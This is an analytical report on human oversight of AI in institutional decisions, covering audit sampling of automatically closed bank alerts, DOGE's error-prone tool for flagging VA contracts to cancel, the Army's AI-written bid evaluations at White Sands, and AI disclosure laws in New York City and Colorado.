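The sample has to be large because errors are rare. If a share *p* of the closures is wrong, the chance that a random sample of *n* closed alerts contains no errors is about (1 − *p*)^*n*. For example, if software closes 10,000 alerts a month and 50 of them should have gone to an investigator, *p* is 0.5%.

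| Alerts in the sample | Chance of finding no errors | Work at 20 minutes an alert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 61% | 33 hours |
| 300 | 22% | 100 hours |
| 600 | 5% | 200 hours |

A bank that checks 100 alerts and finds nothing wrong has therefore learned very little. Twenty minutes may also be too short to investigate an alert properly. Still, even the largest sample here would take about 6% of the time needed to read every alert.

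The choice of sample matters as well as its size. Checking only the alerts just below the threshold is efficient, since errors are most likely there, but it cannot reveal a type of laundering that the model scores as very low risk, so some of the sample should be random. Reviewers should not see the software's score or explanation until they have reached their own view. The sample should also include alerts that people closed, so that the bank can compare them with those the software closed. Amsterdam's pilot did not allow such a comparison.

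Someone other than the compliance officer should check the results, because the officer approved the threshold. Similarly, under the US proposal for independent testing of a bank's programme, the compliance officer and staff who report to that officer would generally not count as independent, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements*. The officer's team can still do routine monthly checks, but the bank should decide in advance how many errors will lead it to lower the threshold or stop automatic closing.

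Police requests provide a second, slower check. When OCBC trains its model, it counts customers whose money the police have ordered it to seize as confirmed mules. A bank could check whether its software had given any of these customers a low score or closed an alert about them. This would find only the cases that the police discovered some other way, but the bank could trace each error to a particular alert, threshold and date.

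## The US veterans department: an AI review of contracts to cancel

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs 170 hospitals and nearly 1,200 clinics, and pays outside companies for much of what they need, from wheelchairs to boiler maintenance. In March 2025 Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer working for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), wrote an AI tool to pick out existing contracts that the VA could cancel. DOGE was President Trump's cost-cutting group, which Elon Musk led at the time.

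ProPublica (2025), a non-profit newsroom, got the code and a list of flagged contracts from a source and showed them to half a dozen experts in AI and procurement, who all called the code flawed. Lavingia's instructions to the AI are public, so readers can see why the tool made many of its mistakes. Its effect on the department's decisions is much harder to establish, because VA had begun cancelling contracts in bulk weeks before the tool existed.

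### A month to review 90,000 contracts

In February 2025 Trump gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants. Lavingia started at VA on 17 March, with at most two weeks left. He had nearly 15 years' experience as a programmer and entrepreneur, but none in health care or government, and no formal training in AI. He finished a first version of the tool on his second day, using AI to help write the code, and spent his first week downloading contracts to his laptop and analysing them.

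The 30-day deadline alone did not require an AI tool. Lavingia told ProPublica that nobody could review 90,000 contracts by hand in that time (the department gives the total as 76,000). He could not have done it alone, but at 20 minutes a contract, the review would take 30,000 hours, or a month's work for about 190 people. VA had nearly 500,000 employees, including the contracting officers who already managed these agreements. Taking 190 people off their normal work would have been expensive, however, and 20 minutes is not long to review a contract.

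### How the tool labelled a contract

The tool sent each contract to a language model from OpenAI. Lavingia said he had to use an older model because VA already had a contract for it. The process had four steps:

1. The program cut the document down to its first 10,000 characters, or about 2,500 words.
2. The model extracted basic facts from this text, such as the contract number, the vendor, the total value and the contracting officer's name. If it could not find a fact, it was to write "Not found".
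3. The model read the same opening text again, labelled the contract "munchable" (suitable for cancelling) or not, and gave a reason.
4. Lavingia put the munchable contracts at the top of a list and gave it to VA employees.

The prompt, the written instructions that Lavingia gave the model, is reproduced in part in ProPublica's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts*. These were its main rules for the third step:

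| What the contract provides | Label |
| --- | --- |
| Direct patient care, such as a bedside nurse | Not munchable |
| Necessary consultants whose work VA staff could not take over | Not munchable |
| Audits, inspections and safety reviews | Not munchable |
| Anything "multiple layers removed" from veterans' care | Munchable |
| Services that VA employees could easily provide | Munchable |
| "Soft services", such as data management and administrative consulting | Munchable |
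| Diversity, equity and inclusion programmes | Munchable |

Lavingia did not define "necessary", "easily" or "multiple layers", so the model had to interpret them itself. The rules about layers and in-house staff mattered most. Nearly every reason the model gave mentioned direct patient care in some form, and in a third of cases its reason was that VA's own staff could do the work.

### Why the errors followed from the design

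The model valued around 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. A contract often contains several sums of money, and the model sometimes picked the wrong one. In other cases the program had given it an outdated version of the contract. The correct values were already in USASpending, a public database, so Lavingia did not need a language model to find them. Waldo Jaquith, who oversaw IT contracting at the Treasury Department, told ProPublica that the tool's makers were looking for information "where it's easy to get, rather than where it's correct".

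ProPublica does not explain why the same figure came up so often, but many documents may have mentioned the spending limit of a shared umbrella agreement. Adding up the column would have exposed the problem, because 1,100 contracts at $34 million come to about $37 billion, more than half of the $67 billion the department had in contracts. The wrong values probably did not change the labels, since in the third step the model used the contract text, not the figures it had extracted. But they would have misled anyone who used the list to look for the largest savings. Lavingia said VA staff later corrected the values.

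Other errors came from applying the rules as written. The model labelled a core part of VA's own procurement system "munchable" because purchasing is several steps removed from patient care. It flagged several contracts for office internet service for the same reason, adding that staff could probably do the work in-house. The prompt contained nothing about how the department works, which contracts it depends on or which ones federal law requires. A person who applied the rules literally might have reached the same result, but most people know that a hospital needs internet service.

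Some of the rules contradicted one another. Lavingia listed 17 kinds of audit and inspection that the model should spare, but the model flagged many such contracts as soft services. In one case, its output described the work as essential to accurate medical records and billing but still flagged the contract as administrative support. The published parts of the prompt include no rule for a contract that fits both an exempt category and a flagged one.

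The maintenance contract for ceiling lifts, which hospital staff use to move patients, shows a different problem. The model wrote "Not found" for every fact about this contract, then labelled it munchable, a recommendation to cancel, on the assumption that it covered administrative work. Lavingia had told the model to spare maintenance of critical medical equipment, but it could not apply that rule without knowing what the contract was for. His instructions let it report a missing fact but apparently gave it no way to indicate that it could not judge, whereas the models that Castleman and colleagues tested on CVs could decline to choose.

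The model flagged more than 500 contracts for services that Lavingia had listed as easy to bring in-house, such as call centres, training and basic IT support. A contract's first pages don't show whether the department has staff free to do the work. Lavingia later acknowledged that VA could not hire people to do it because of a hiring freeze, and the department was also planning to cut about 80,000 jobs. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, said that outside companies often provide these services more cheaply, and that taking them in-house could draw staff away from patients.

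Lavingia revised the prompt, but ProPublica found that the only past errors he corrected were contracts an earlier version had failed to flag. He thought a DOGE colleague had probably complained that the tool was not aggressive enough. These corrections could only produce more flags, including more wrong ones. Amsterdam's officials, by contrast, re-investigated the applications their model had flagged and counted the mistakes.

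A newer model that read whole contracts would have avoided some of these errors, particularly the wrong values and the guess about the ceiling lifts. But reading them would not have established how many layers from the bedside were too many, or whether the department had staff to spare for a call centre. ProPublica's examples show what kinds of mistakes the tool made, but not how often it made them. Some of the contracts it flagged may well have been wasteful.

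### What the department had already cancelled

Reports on this case often give the number of flagged contracts alongside the number cancelled, but the two figures mostly come from different processes.

| Date | Event or count | Contracts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 2025 | DOGE staff draw up a list to cancel | More than 870 |
| Early March 2025 | VA announces cancellations | 585 |
| 18 March 2025 | Lavingia writes the first version of the tool | – |
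| June 2025 | ProPublica's count of contracts the tool flagged | More than 2,000 |
| June 2025 | VA's figure for cancellations | Nearly 600 |
| June 2025 | Count of cancellations by Democrats on a Senate committee | 655 |
| September 2026 | Inspector general's count of terminations | 435, plus 100 later reinstated |

People drew up the February list, according to *Facing painful cuts, the VA reported dubious savings to DOGE* (Fahrenthold, Nehamas and Singer-Vine, 2025), a New York Times investigation. DOGE staff looked mainly for contracts categorised as consulting or research. VA employees objected that many of these contracts paid for vital work, but the department's leaders cut them anyway, and Secretary Doug Collins announced nearly $2 billion in cancellations on 25 February. Within two hours, the acting head of VA's health service emailed senior officials about more than 100 of the cancellations,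 warning of serious damage to clinical trials and effects on cancer care and suicide prevention, and asked them to reconsider. The next morning a senior contracting official halted all terminations in progress.

The Department of Veterans Affairs then announced a shorter list in early March. Its press release, *VA to terminate 585 non-mission-critical or duplicative contracts* (2025), describes a review of nearly 2,000 professional services contracts. Lavingia had not yet arrived, so most of the "nearly 600" cancellations almost certainly began without his tool.

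### How much the tool influenced

ProPublica found at least two dozen contracts that the tool had flagged and the VA had cancelled. One paid for maintaining a gene sequencing device used in cancer research, and another for analysing blood samples for a VA research project. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, reports in *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts* (2025) that the reporters checked public contracting records and spoke to people who knew what the contracts did.

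An overlap of this size does not show that the tool caused the cancellations. If the tool had flagged 2,000 of 76,000 contracts at random, and VA had cancelled 600 without seeing the list, about 16 contracts would have appeared on both. Both lists also focused on consulting and administrative work, which would make the overlap larger. The true overlap may be well above two dozen, because VA refused to release details of its cancellations, but even a large overlap could have come from shared criteria.

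Lavingia told Fahrenthold and colleagues that he had identified more than 4,000 potential new cuts and that nobody seemed to listen. (ProPublica's figure may be smaller because its source supplied results from the first attempts to use the code.) He thought DOGE had lost its credibility at VA in February. He has an interest in playing down the harm his tool did, but other evidence supports him. The department cancelled more than 350 contracts from DOGE's original list. If that count is comparable to the inspector general's 535 terminations, including those VA reversed, then fewer than 185 came from anywhere else, and the tool was only one possible source of those.

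The tool could also have affected contracts that VA did not terminate, since VA can shrink a contract or let it expire. VA told the Times that it had found 31,000 contracts it could end or reduce, but it did not provide a list. Nobody outside the department can tell whether Lavingia's labels contributed to that number.

Senator Richard Blumenthal went further than this evidence allows when he criticised the use of AI to find keywords that then "result in wholesale slashing" (*Democrats raise alarm over AI-driven contract cuts at VA*, Washington Technology, 2025), because the wholesale cuts came first. At the same forum, a contractor described losing his contract to fix glitches between VA systems that kept veterans from getting benefits. That is a serious harm, but ProPublica does not report that the tool had flagged his contract.

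### What human review amounted to

VA's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, said that VA employees, including contracting experts and senior staff, reviewed contracts several times before cancelling them. Lavingia also said that VA terminated no contract without human review, and that he would never recommend that anyone run his code and follow its output. VA employees told ProPublica that they could not see who made the final decisions.

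The best evidence about the quality of review concerns the February list. Military Times' *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds* (2026) summarises a report by VA's inspector general. On 21 February 2025 VA told its officials to review 1,049 contract actions, get the necessary approvals and report back in under 11 hours. Some offices missed the deadline, and four days later VA's senior advisers and DOGE representatives ordered the terminations anyway. An internal email sent before Lavingia arrived gave employees at most 255 characters to explain why a contract was essential.

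Blumenthal and Senator Angus King quote the department's claim that its experts could stop a cancellation that would harm veterans, in a letter published by the Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee (2025). But according to an earlier letter from the committee, Collins had acknowledged to King that the department at first disregarded the experts' feedback. The experts had knowledge of the contracts that the model lacked, but they had neither the time to explain it nor the authority to make the department act on their objections.

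By the time Lavingia delivered his list, VA's leaders had been through an embarrassing reversal and were treating DOGE's suggestions more sceptically. Their scepticism probably protected veterans better than any formal procedure did. If Lavingia had delivered the same list a month earlier, the department might have cancelled hundreds of contracts from it before anyone could object.

### What the inspector general looked into

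On 13 June 2025, a week after ProPublica's investigation, Blumenthal and King asked the inspector general to review the cancellations. They wanted to know which contracts VA had terminated among those Lavingia had identified, what instructions he had received, who had approved his code, and how he had protected personal data. They also asked whether any use of AI had broken a rule, and when and to what extent career experts had taken part.

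In the report, published in September 2026, the inspector general reviewed 2,210 contract actions and found that VA had terminated 435, with a total value of about $1.1 billion. That total includes money already spent, so it is not the amount saved. Consulting services made up 86% of the terminated actions. Of the 267 terminations with completed settlements, 117 cost VA about $10.6 million in total and the rest cost nothing. Contracting officials had generally followed federal rules, and the inspector general made no recommendations. VA said the report confirmed that it had cancelled wasteful contracts and saved more than $1 billion.

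The lists VA sent to Congress were badly wrong. In May 2025 it reported 446 terminations worth $120.9 billion, including one contract listed at more than $21 billion that was worth about $74 million. This resembles the tool's error with the $34 million contracts, but a VA official blamed a dashboard that had miscalculated the values. In July VA listed 1,667 contracts as terminated or being terminated, but it had terminated only 366. Many of the others were orders for things like prosthetics that had ended normally, according to *The $21 Billion Contract That Was Worth $74 Million* (2026), a summary by the commentary site Bureaucracy Times.

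Neither Military Times nor Bureaucracy Times reports any finding about Lavingia's tool. The senators' most useful question was which of his flagged contracts VA terminated, and there is still no public answer.

One case in the report complicates the criticism of the AI. On 25 February 2025 VA terminated a contract for auditing the invoices of companies that carry out medical disability examinations, and it took about six months to reinstate it. Three weeks after the termination, Lavingia wrote a prompt that told the model to spare financial audits. People in a hurry had already made the kind of mistake his rules were meant to prevent, although his tool then made the same kind of mistake.

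### Which parts of a pathway were missing, and who could have supplied them

As far as is known, nobody wrote down what the list was for before the first run. Lavingia's warning not to follow his code blindly would have been a good start to a use case, but he gave it to reporters after DOGE had dismissed him. Collins, or Cary Volpert, whom DOGE had sent to lead the search for cuts at VA, could have required staff to use the labels only to set the order in which they read contracts. VA's clinicians and contracting officers could have defined direct patient care and checked 50 flagged contracts before anyone used the rest.

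MeriTalk's *GAO* reports that the Department of Homeland Security responded to the same presidential directives by sorting more than 17,000 contracts into "mission critical", "mission essential" and "other", and having its component agencies recommend what to do with each. This put the judgement with offices closer to the work, but the department's savings figures were unreliable because nearly $10 billion of the $10.5 billion it claimed came from ending IT contracts whose services it still had to buy elsewhere.

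DOGE could easily have made the tool refer a contract to a person before labeling it if the record was full of "Not found" entries, the contract matched conflicting rules, or its value differed from the one in the public database. The tool also extracted the contracting officer's name, so DOGE could have asked that officer what would happen if the contract ended.

Responsibility for the decisions was the hardest part to identify. Contracting officials terminated the contracts on instructions from VA's senior advisers, DOGE representatives and the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency. An official who signs a termination under such instructions is much like Zeiser's recruiter, whose name is on a choice that reflects other people's judgements. Collins answered to Congress for the whole exercise, and he could have named one official to decide each contract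 and defend the decision.

The companies had no reliable way to learn that software had flagged them. Lavingia published a version of his code in late March, with Musk's approval, and some contractors then wrote to ask him how to keep their contracts or why they had lost them. Publishing the code was unusually open, but VA should have answered those questions, because Lavingia did not decide what to cancel.

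VA built a database to track cancellations in April 2025, a few weeks after he delivered his list. The database could have recorded who proposed each cancellation, whether the tool had flagged the contract, what staff said and who decided. VA could then have answered the senators' question by matching contract numbers, if the model had copied them correctly.

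## The White Sands contract: AI in the evaluation of bids

The veterans department's tool picked out existing contracts to cancel, but AI can also affect who wins a new one. In 2026, TRAX International Corporation went to court after losing a US Army contract worth roughly $450 million. It argued that the Army's evaluation of its bid contained an AI "hallucination", a plausible statement that the software had made up. The court rejected the challenge in September 2026, but by then it had emerged that an AI tool had written evaluations of all three bids during the competition, and that officials judging the bids had seen them.

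### How the Army chose a winner

The contract is for engineering support at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. The government awards contracts like this through a "source selection". An evaluation board reads the proposals, writes findings (mainly strengths and weaknesses) and rates each proposal. A senior official, the source selection authority, then compares the bidders and picks one. This official is the decision owner. Federal acquisition rules let the official use reports prepared by others, but the decision must reflect the official's "independent judgment" and the reasons must be in writing.

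*TRAX International Corporation* (2026), a decision by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes the competition. GAO works for Congress and hears protests from losing bidders. The Army asked for proposals on 23 May 2025 and received three. It said it would weigh mission capability, past performance, small business participation, and price. The first three together counted for significantly more than price, so the Army could pay more for a better proposal if it explained why. The table compares TRAX with the winner, Southwest Range Services, a joint venture that held the existing contract.

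| | TRAX | Southwest Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Management and staffing (part of mission capability) | Outstanding: 1 significant strength, 2 strengths | Outstanding: 2 significant strengths, 4 strengths |
| Continuity of operations (part of mission capability) | Good: 2 strengths, 1 weakness | Outstanding: 3 significant strengths |
| Past performance | Substantial confidence | Substantial confidence |
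| Small business participation | Outstanding | Outstanding |
| Evaluated price | $419,992,258 | $449,372,096 |

The selection authority saw no meaningful difference in past performance or small business participation, so he weighed mission capability against price. He decided that Southwest Range's technical advantage justified a price $29.4 million, or about 7%, higher than TRAX's.

### The weakness that the Army withdrew

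The dispute began with the only weakness in the table. Bidders had to explain how they would take over the existing workforce without interrupting the work. The Army marked TRAX down for proposing to do this by mirroring the missile range's organisational structure. TRAX replied that its proposal mentioned mirroring only once, in a different section, and that the section on taking over staff did not propose it. The Army conceded that it had assigned the weakness by mistake.

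TRAX says the Army never explained how the mistake happened. In its complaint, filed in late July 2026 in the US Court of Federal Claims, TRAX says the weakness was "a classic AI hallucination" and that nobody on the evaluation board checked it before the board sent its report to the selection authority (Federal News Network, *Lawsuit over Army's use of AI in contract award could increase transparency*, 2026). The Army said that the selection authority had not used AI to evaluate proposals but, according to TRAX, "refused to say" whether the board had.

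The error alone is poor evidence of AI. Language models invent references, but the word "mirroring" was in the proposal, and a tired evaluator could easily have attached it to the wrong section. Either mistake would have produced the same sentence in the board's report. Telling them apart would require knowing who or what wrote the sentence, and which page of the proposal it was based on.

### Why GAO let the award stand

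TRAX had first taken its case to GAO, which denied the protest on 14 May 2026. A losing bidder there has to show both an error and prejudice, meaning that it would have had a substantial chance of winning without the error. GAO agreed that the weakness was a mistake but found no prejudice. When the selection authority explained why Southwest Range's proposal was better, he wrote only about strengths, not the weakness. The weakness also fell under continuity of operations, the less important part of mission capability.

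In the complaint quoted in Washington Technology's *Contractor alleges Army inappropriately used AI to make $450M contract award*, TRAX argues that there was "a reasonable possibility" that removing the weakness would have changed the result, because the Army was paying $29.4 million more for Southwest Range. The Army does have to justify a premium of that size, and a smaller technical advantage makes that harder. But removing the weakness would have changed little, because the two companies would still have had four ordinary strengths each, and Southwest Range would still have had five significant strengths to TRAX's one.

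If the selection authority relied on Southwest Range's strengths, then the Army agreed to pay a $29.4 million premium because of those findings, and it matters where they came from. TRAX made this argument too, complaining that the record did not show whether a board member or a machine had identified them.

GAO's decision does not discuss AI. A footnote says that GAO reviewed and rejected the arguments it did not address individually, so the allegation about AI failed without a published reason. The reason may be that GAO asks whether a finding is reasonable given the record and the published criteria, and a finding that matches the proposal can pass that test regardless of who wrote it.

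GAO did compare three of the five significant strengths with the proposals. The first was Southwest Range's plan to keep 100% of the existing staff. TRAX pointed to a figure of 97% in the proposal, but GAO found that this was the share of staff the company had kept when its existing contract began in 2019. The second was Southwest Range's short chain of command. TRAX said its own was shorter because it had proposed fewer management hours, but the organisation charts showed that several TRAX departments reported through a deputy, while Southwest Range's reported directly to the programme manager. The third was software for sharing knowledge among staff, and GAO found the board's assessment of it reasonable as well. These checks are the best evidence that the result was sound, even if AI was used in the evaluation.

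### The reports that the Army called a test

The court case revealed that an Army analyst had used an AI platform called FAST TRACK to generate evaluations of the three White Sands proposals. The analyst had been assigned to test the platform to find out whether the Army could use it in future source selections. National Law Review's *Government Use of AI to Evaluate Proposals Comes Under Scrutiny* summarises the ruling, whose public version is dated 22 September 2026.

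The government first told the court that the board had looked at only one of these evaluations, of the third bidder, and had found it "not useable". It argued that the reports had never entered the contract file and did not belong in the administrative record, the set of documents on which a court reviews an agency's decision. Later declarations corrected this account, disclosing that the evaluations of TRAX and Southwest Range had also gone to the contracting officer and two members of the board.

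The court ordered the Army to add all three reports to the record because they were relevant, had probably been written during the evaluation, and had reached officials involved in the decision. They were relevant because they assessed the actual bids. The government had claimed they were written after the evaluation. For the court, it was enough that officials had considered a report, whether or not they trusted it or relied on it.

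Once the reports were in the record, the parties could compare them with the board's findings. Several passages in the board's evaluation of the third bidder were nearly identical, sentence for sentence, to the AI's evaluation, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the board had found the output unusable. The analyst could in principle have fed the board's draft into the tool, but the court took the overlap as a sign that the AI's text may have informed the board's. A file showing when each version was saved could have shown which came first.

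None of this helped TRAX, because the AI reports overlapped very little with the board's findings on TRAX and Southwest Range, and TRAX could not trace any error in the findings it challenged to the AI. If FAST TRACK had produced the mistaken weakness about mirroring, TRAX should have been able to find it in the report on its own bid. Hallucination therefore looks like a less likely explanation than it did in July, although a board member could have used another tool that left no report.

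National Law Review's *The AI Paper Trail* quotes the court as holding that "more is needed" to show improper reliance on AI. Courts normally defer to an agency's judgement on the merits of bids. TRAX argued that an algorithm's output should not receive this deference, and asked the court to give the board's findings less of it because AI might have shaped them. The court refused, since TRAX had not shown why any use of AI undermined the findings. The third bidder, which was not suing, may have had the best grounds for complaint because its evaluation shared text with the AI's.

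The Army's first account led the court to order the government, on 5 October, to provide more information about its declarations. Three days later, Lyskawa (2026) reported in *Gov't Attys Could Face Sanctions Over AI Use Omissions* that a judge of the same court had ordered four government attorneys to explain why they should not be sanctioned for misstating how the Army had used AI to evaluate proposals. The report almost certainly concerns the same case.

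The Army sensibly wanted to find out whether FAST TRACK was good enough for future competitions, but it didn't keep the test separate from a live one. The analyst could have run the tool on proposals from a finished competition and compared its findings with those of the original board, much as Amsterdam first ran its welfare model on old applications. Or the analyst could have used the White Sands bids without sending the results to anyone working on those bids. Once the contracting officer and the board had the reports, the Army could no longer show that it had used the tool only as a test.

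### Signing findings of unknown origin

The Army's assurance that the selection authority did not use AI may be true, but it does not address TRAX's complaint, because he relied on the board's findings. If AI produced one of those findings and nobody checked it, any error in it could affect his decision just as if he had used AI himself.

Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, describes an extreme version. A selection authority with too few staff and a tight deadline uses an AI assistant to rate the proposals, draft the narratives and recommend a winner. The official reads its fifty-page report, finds no apparent errors, and adopts it as the agency's evaluation and decision. But the official can detect an invented reference only by opening the proposal to the cited page, and a report that reads well gives little reason to do so.

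Selection authorities have always relied on findings they did not write, and the rules allow it. Human boards make mistakes too, but a board member who writes a finding can be asked about it, and can say which page it came from or admit to having misread it. In Zeiser's terms, the member is answerable for the finding, whereas the selection authority, who signed the decision, is accountable for it. If a finding came from a tool and nobody checked and adopted it, nobody is answerable for it, and the selection authority's seniority does not change that.

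US law already provides some protection here, whether or not AI is used. *COFC Reminds Army to Sufficiently Document its Technical Evaluation* (Perry, 2026) describes a January 2026 case in which the Court of Federal Claims blocked an Army order won by LogiCore. The losing bidder, Eleit Technology, argued that the Army gave no rationale connecting either proposal to the ratings it received, and the court agreed. A board that pastes in AI ratings without reasons would have the same problem.

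But this rule is better at exposing missing reasons than false ones, and language models are good at producing reasons. A board could paste in a fluent AI-written rationale for every rating, and its record would look better documented than one people wrote in a hurry. In August the lawyer Ira Rushing told Federal News Network that agencies now had to prove that a human had "meaningfully reviewed" whatever AI produced. The September ruling did not go that far, and left TRAX to show that the AI had caused an error.

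That burden is heavy when the agency holds the evidence. TRAX got the reports only because the court ordered them into the record after the government's first description of them proved incomplete. The ruling also helps only where a report exists. A National Law Review article on "shadow AI" describes evaluators who use AI tools without official approval to summarise proposals, compare bidders or draft the board's report. An evaluator who does this in a private chatbot account may leave nothing for a court to order into the record. The September ruling does not require agencies to keep every AI analysis either. An agency that runs an official test and files the results is therefore easier to challenge than one that lets its staff use whatever AI tools they like, which discourages agencies from testing officially and keeping records.

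### What bidders find out, and when

Before TRAX, Salient CRGT alleged that part of the Defense Department had improperly used AI instead of people to evaluate bids. Washington Technology reports that GAO treated the allegations as abandoned and dismissed them in a decision dated 5 January 2026. GAO usually treats an argument as abandoned when the protester does not answer the agency's response to it. The dismissal is therefore little evidence of whether the allegations were true, or whether GAO would object to such a use of AI.

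Alan Chvotkin, a procurement lawyer, wants solicitations to state whether and where the agency will use AI, which would leave bidders with less to guess. He distinguishes between software that checks whether a proposal meets the formal requirements and software that evaluates its merits. The distinction is useful because a bidder can easily prove an error in the formal check. A company can point to a required form that the software wrongly reported missing, but it can only disagree if the software underrates its staffing plan.

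Several recent Defense Department solicitations mention AI assistance with bid evaluation. In a notice, US Special Operations Command reserves final judgements for government staff. Such a promise is better than saying nothing, since companies then know they can ask about the use of AI. On its own, though, it would not have helped TRAX, because a government official did make the final judgement at White Sands. The dispute was about the findings he relied on.

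The closest thing to a general rule is memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025 by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how federal agencies are run. It sets stricter requirements for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies that use such systems must, among other things, test them beforehand, assess their likely impact, monitor them, train their operators, ensure human oversight, and offer affected people a way to appeal.

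Few civilian agencies report their use of AI in bid evaluation as high-impact, according to David Timm, a lawyer at Burr & Forman. He concludes that they either have not adopted the minimum practices or have not disclosed that they did. A third possibility is that the agencies do not think OMB's definition of high-impact applies. They could say that evaluators only consult the AI, so it is not a principal basis for the award, or that losing a contract does not affect a company's rights. The Army could have made the first argument at White Sands, where it described FAST TRACK as a failed experiment. OMB's definition depends on how much weight the AI's output carried, which the agency is best placed to judge and has a motive to understate. The court's test is much easier for an outsider to apply, because it depends only on whether officials considered the output.

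No federal acquisition rule yet deals specifically with AI in evaluating bids, though by October 2026 there were calls for a standard. National Law Review suggests that losing bidders use their debriefing, the meeting or letter in which an agency explains its decision, to ask whether anyone generated AI reports on their proposals, when, and who received them. These are good questions because the agency can answer them from records without admitting that it relied on the reports. The answers need checking, since the government's first answers in court in the White Sands case were wrong.

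### India's tender tool, where each suggestion needs a decision

A 2026 Indian specification for a tool that helps officials draft tenders requires an official to accept, change or reject each of the AI's suggestions, and the system logs every action. If the White Sands board had worked this way, the log would have shown whether the weakness about mirroring began as a software suggestion and which member accepted it, and the Army could have answered TRAX's question quickly.

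The Indian tool is not an exact comparison, since it helps to write the tender and does not judge the bids. Drafting is arguably a safer use of AI than evaluation, because every bidder reads the finished tender and can query a strange requirement before the deadline. An evaluation board's findings stay confidential until after the award, and even then a company may see only part of them. The stronger record-keeping would therefore be more useful in evaluation, where the Army did without it.

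A log of this kind can be complete even if the official barely read the suggestions. If an official accepts 200 suggestions in ten minutes, an auditor could at least see that from the times of the clicks. Where more is at stake, an agency could ask for more than a click. For a weakness that may lose a company the contract, it could require the evaluator to cite the page of the proposal that supports the finding. Anyone trying to do that for TRAX's weakness would have found the word "mirroring" in the wrong section.

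## What the law requires: New York City, Colorado and the European Union

Laws in New York City, Colorado and the European Union require organisations to disclose, explain or supervise their use of AI in some decisions about individuals, even if no one sues. Bidders at White Sands, by contrast, learned about the Army's AI reports only because a court ordered the reports into the record.

One example makes the laws easier to compare. Suppose 400 people apply for a job. On 1 February 2027 the employer's AI tool ranks them, and an applicant called Elena comes 212th. The recruiter reads the top 40 applications and rejects the other 360 applicants that day without opening their files.

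### New York City: audits that few employers publish

Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers software that produces a score, classification or recommendation and "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement in hiring or promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection defined that phrase narrowly. A tool counts only if the employer:

- relies on its output alone;
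- gives the output more weight than any other criterion; or
- uses it to overrule a conclusion reached some other way, including by a person.

The law covers the tool that ranked Elena, because her rank alone ruled her out. If the recruiter had skimmed every file and treated the rank as one factor among several, the employer could have decided that the law did not apply without anyone outside the company knowing.

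An employer with a covered tool needs an audit by an independent auditor, less than a year old, and must publish a summary. The audit compares groups by sex, race and ethnicity:

impact ratio = (selection rate for a group) / (selection rate for the group selected most often).

If the top 40 included 24 of 200 men and 16 of 200 women, the selection rates would be 12% and 8%, and the women's ratio would be 0.67, below the regulators' rule of thumb of 0.8. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so the employer can publish the figure and keep using the tool. The audit also leaves out age and disability, two of the grounds on which Derek Mobley is suing Workday.

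Employers must tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it, and a notice in the job advertisement is enough. A candidate may ask for a different selection process, but the employer does not have to offer one or explain a rejection.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 bias audits and 13 notices. Some of the other employers may not use automated hiring tools, and others may have decided that the law doesn't apply because their recruiters' judgement outweighs the software. An outsider cannot distinguish these employers from those breaking the law.

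In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025 (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). He called enforcement "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). His staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, whereas the city had found one (RiskTemplate, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026).

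According to the Comptroller's newsletter, which the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, the city had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI. Applicants then often don't know about the tool either, so they have no reason to complain. An employer that breaks every part of the law is therefore harder to catch than one that publishes an audit with a mistake.

### Colorado: an explanation after a rejection

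Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, signed on 14 May 2026, focuses on individual decisions rather than on audits of tools. It covers decisions about a person's access to education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care and essential government services. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 if an AI output "materially influences" them, which means the output must be more than a minor factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking people or narrowing the options.

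Unlike New York City's law, Colorado's does not require the output to outweigh everything else. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) stresses that an employer cannot avoid the law just by having a person review each output.

It can be hard to tell whether a tool's output affected a decision, because a recruiter and a good tool will sometimes agree independently. In October, Colorado's Department of Law, which the attorney general heads, proposed that if a decision-maker sees a tool's result and the decision matches it, the tool would be presumed to have had a material influence, even if the manager interviewed every candidate and read their files (National Law Review's *Colorado's AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026)). The employer could rebut this with evidence of independent judgement, such as interview notes, which would be most convincing if the manager wrote them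 before seeing the score.

The department adopted its final rules on 19 November. Under them, an output may materially influence a decision if it filters what the decision-maker considers, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado's New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026). The ranking determined which files Elena's recruiter opened, so her employer would have five duties:

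1. Notify applicants before using the tool. A prominent public notice near the point of application is enough.
2. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, explain in plain language what it decided and what role the AI played. The employer must also tell Elena her rights and how to find out the tool's name, version, developer and data sources.
3. On request, tell her how to obtain her personal data and correct errors.
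4. On request, offer meaningful human review "to the extent commercially reasonable".
5. Keep records that show its compliance for at least three years.

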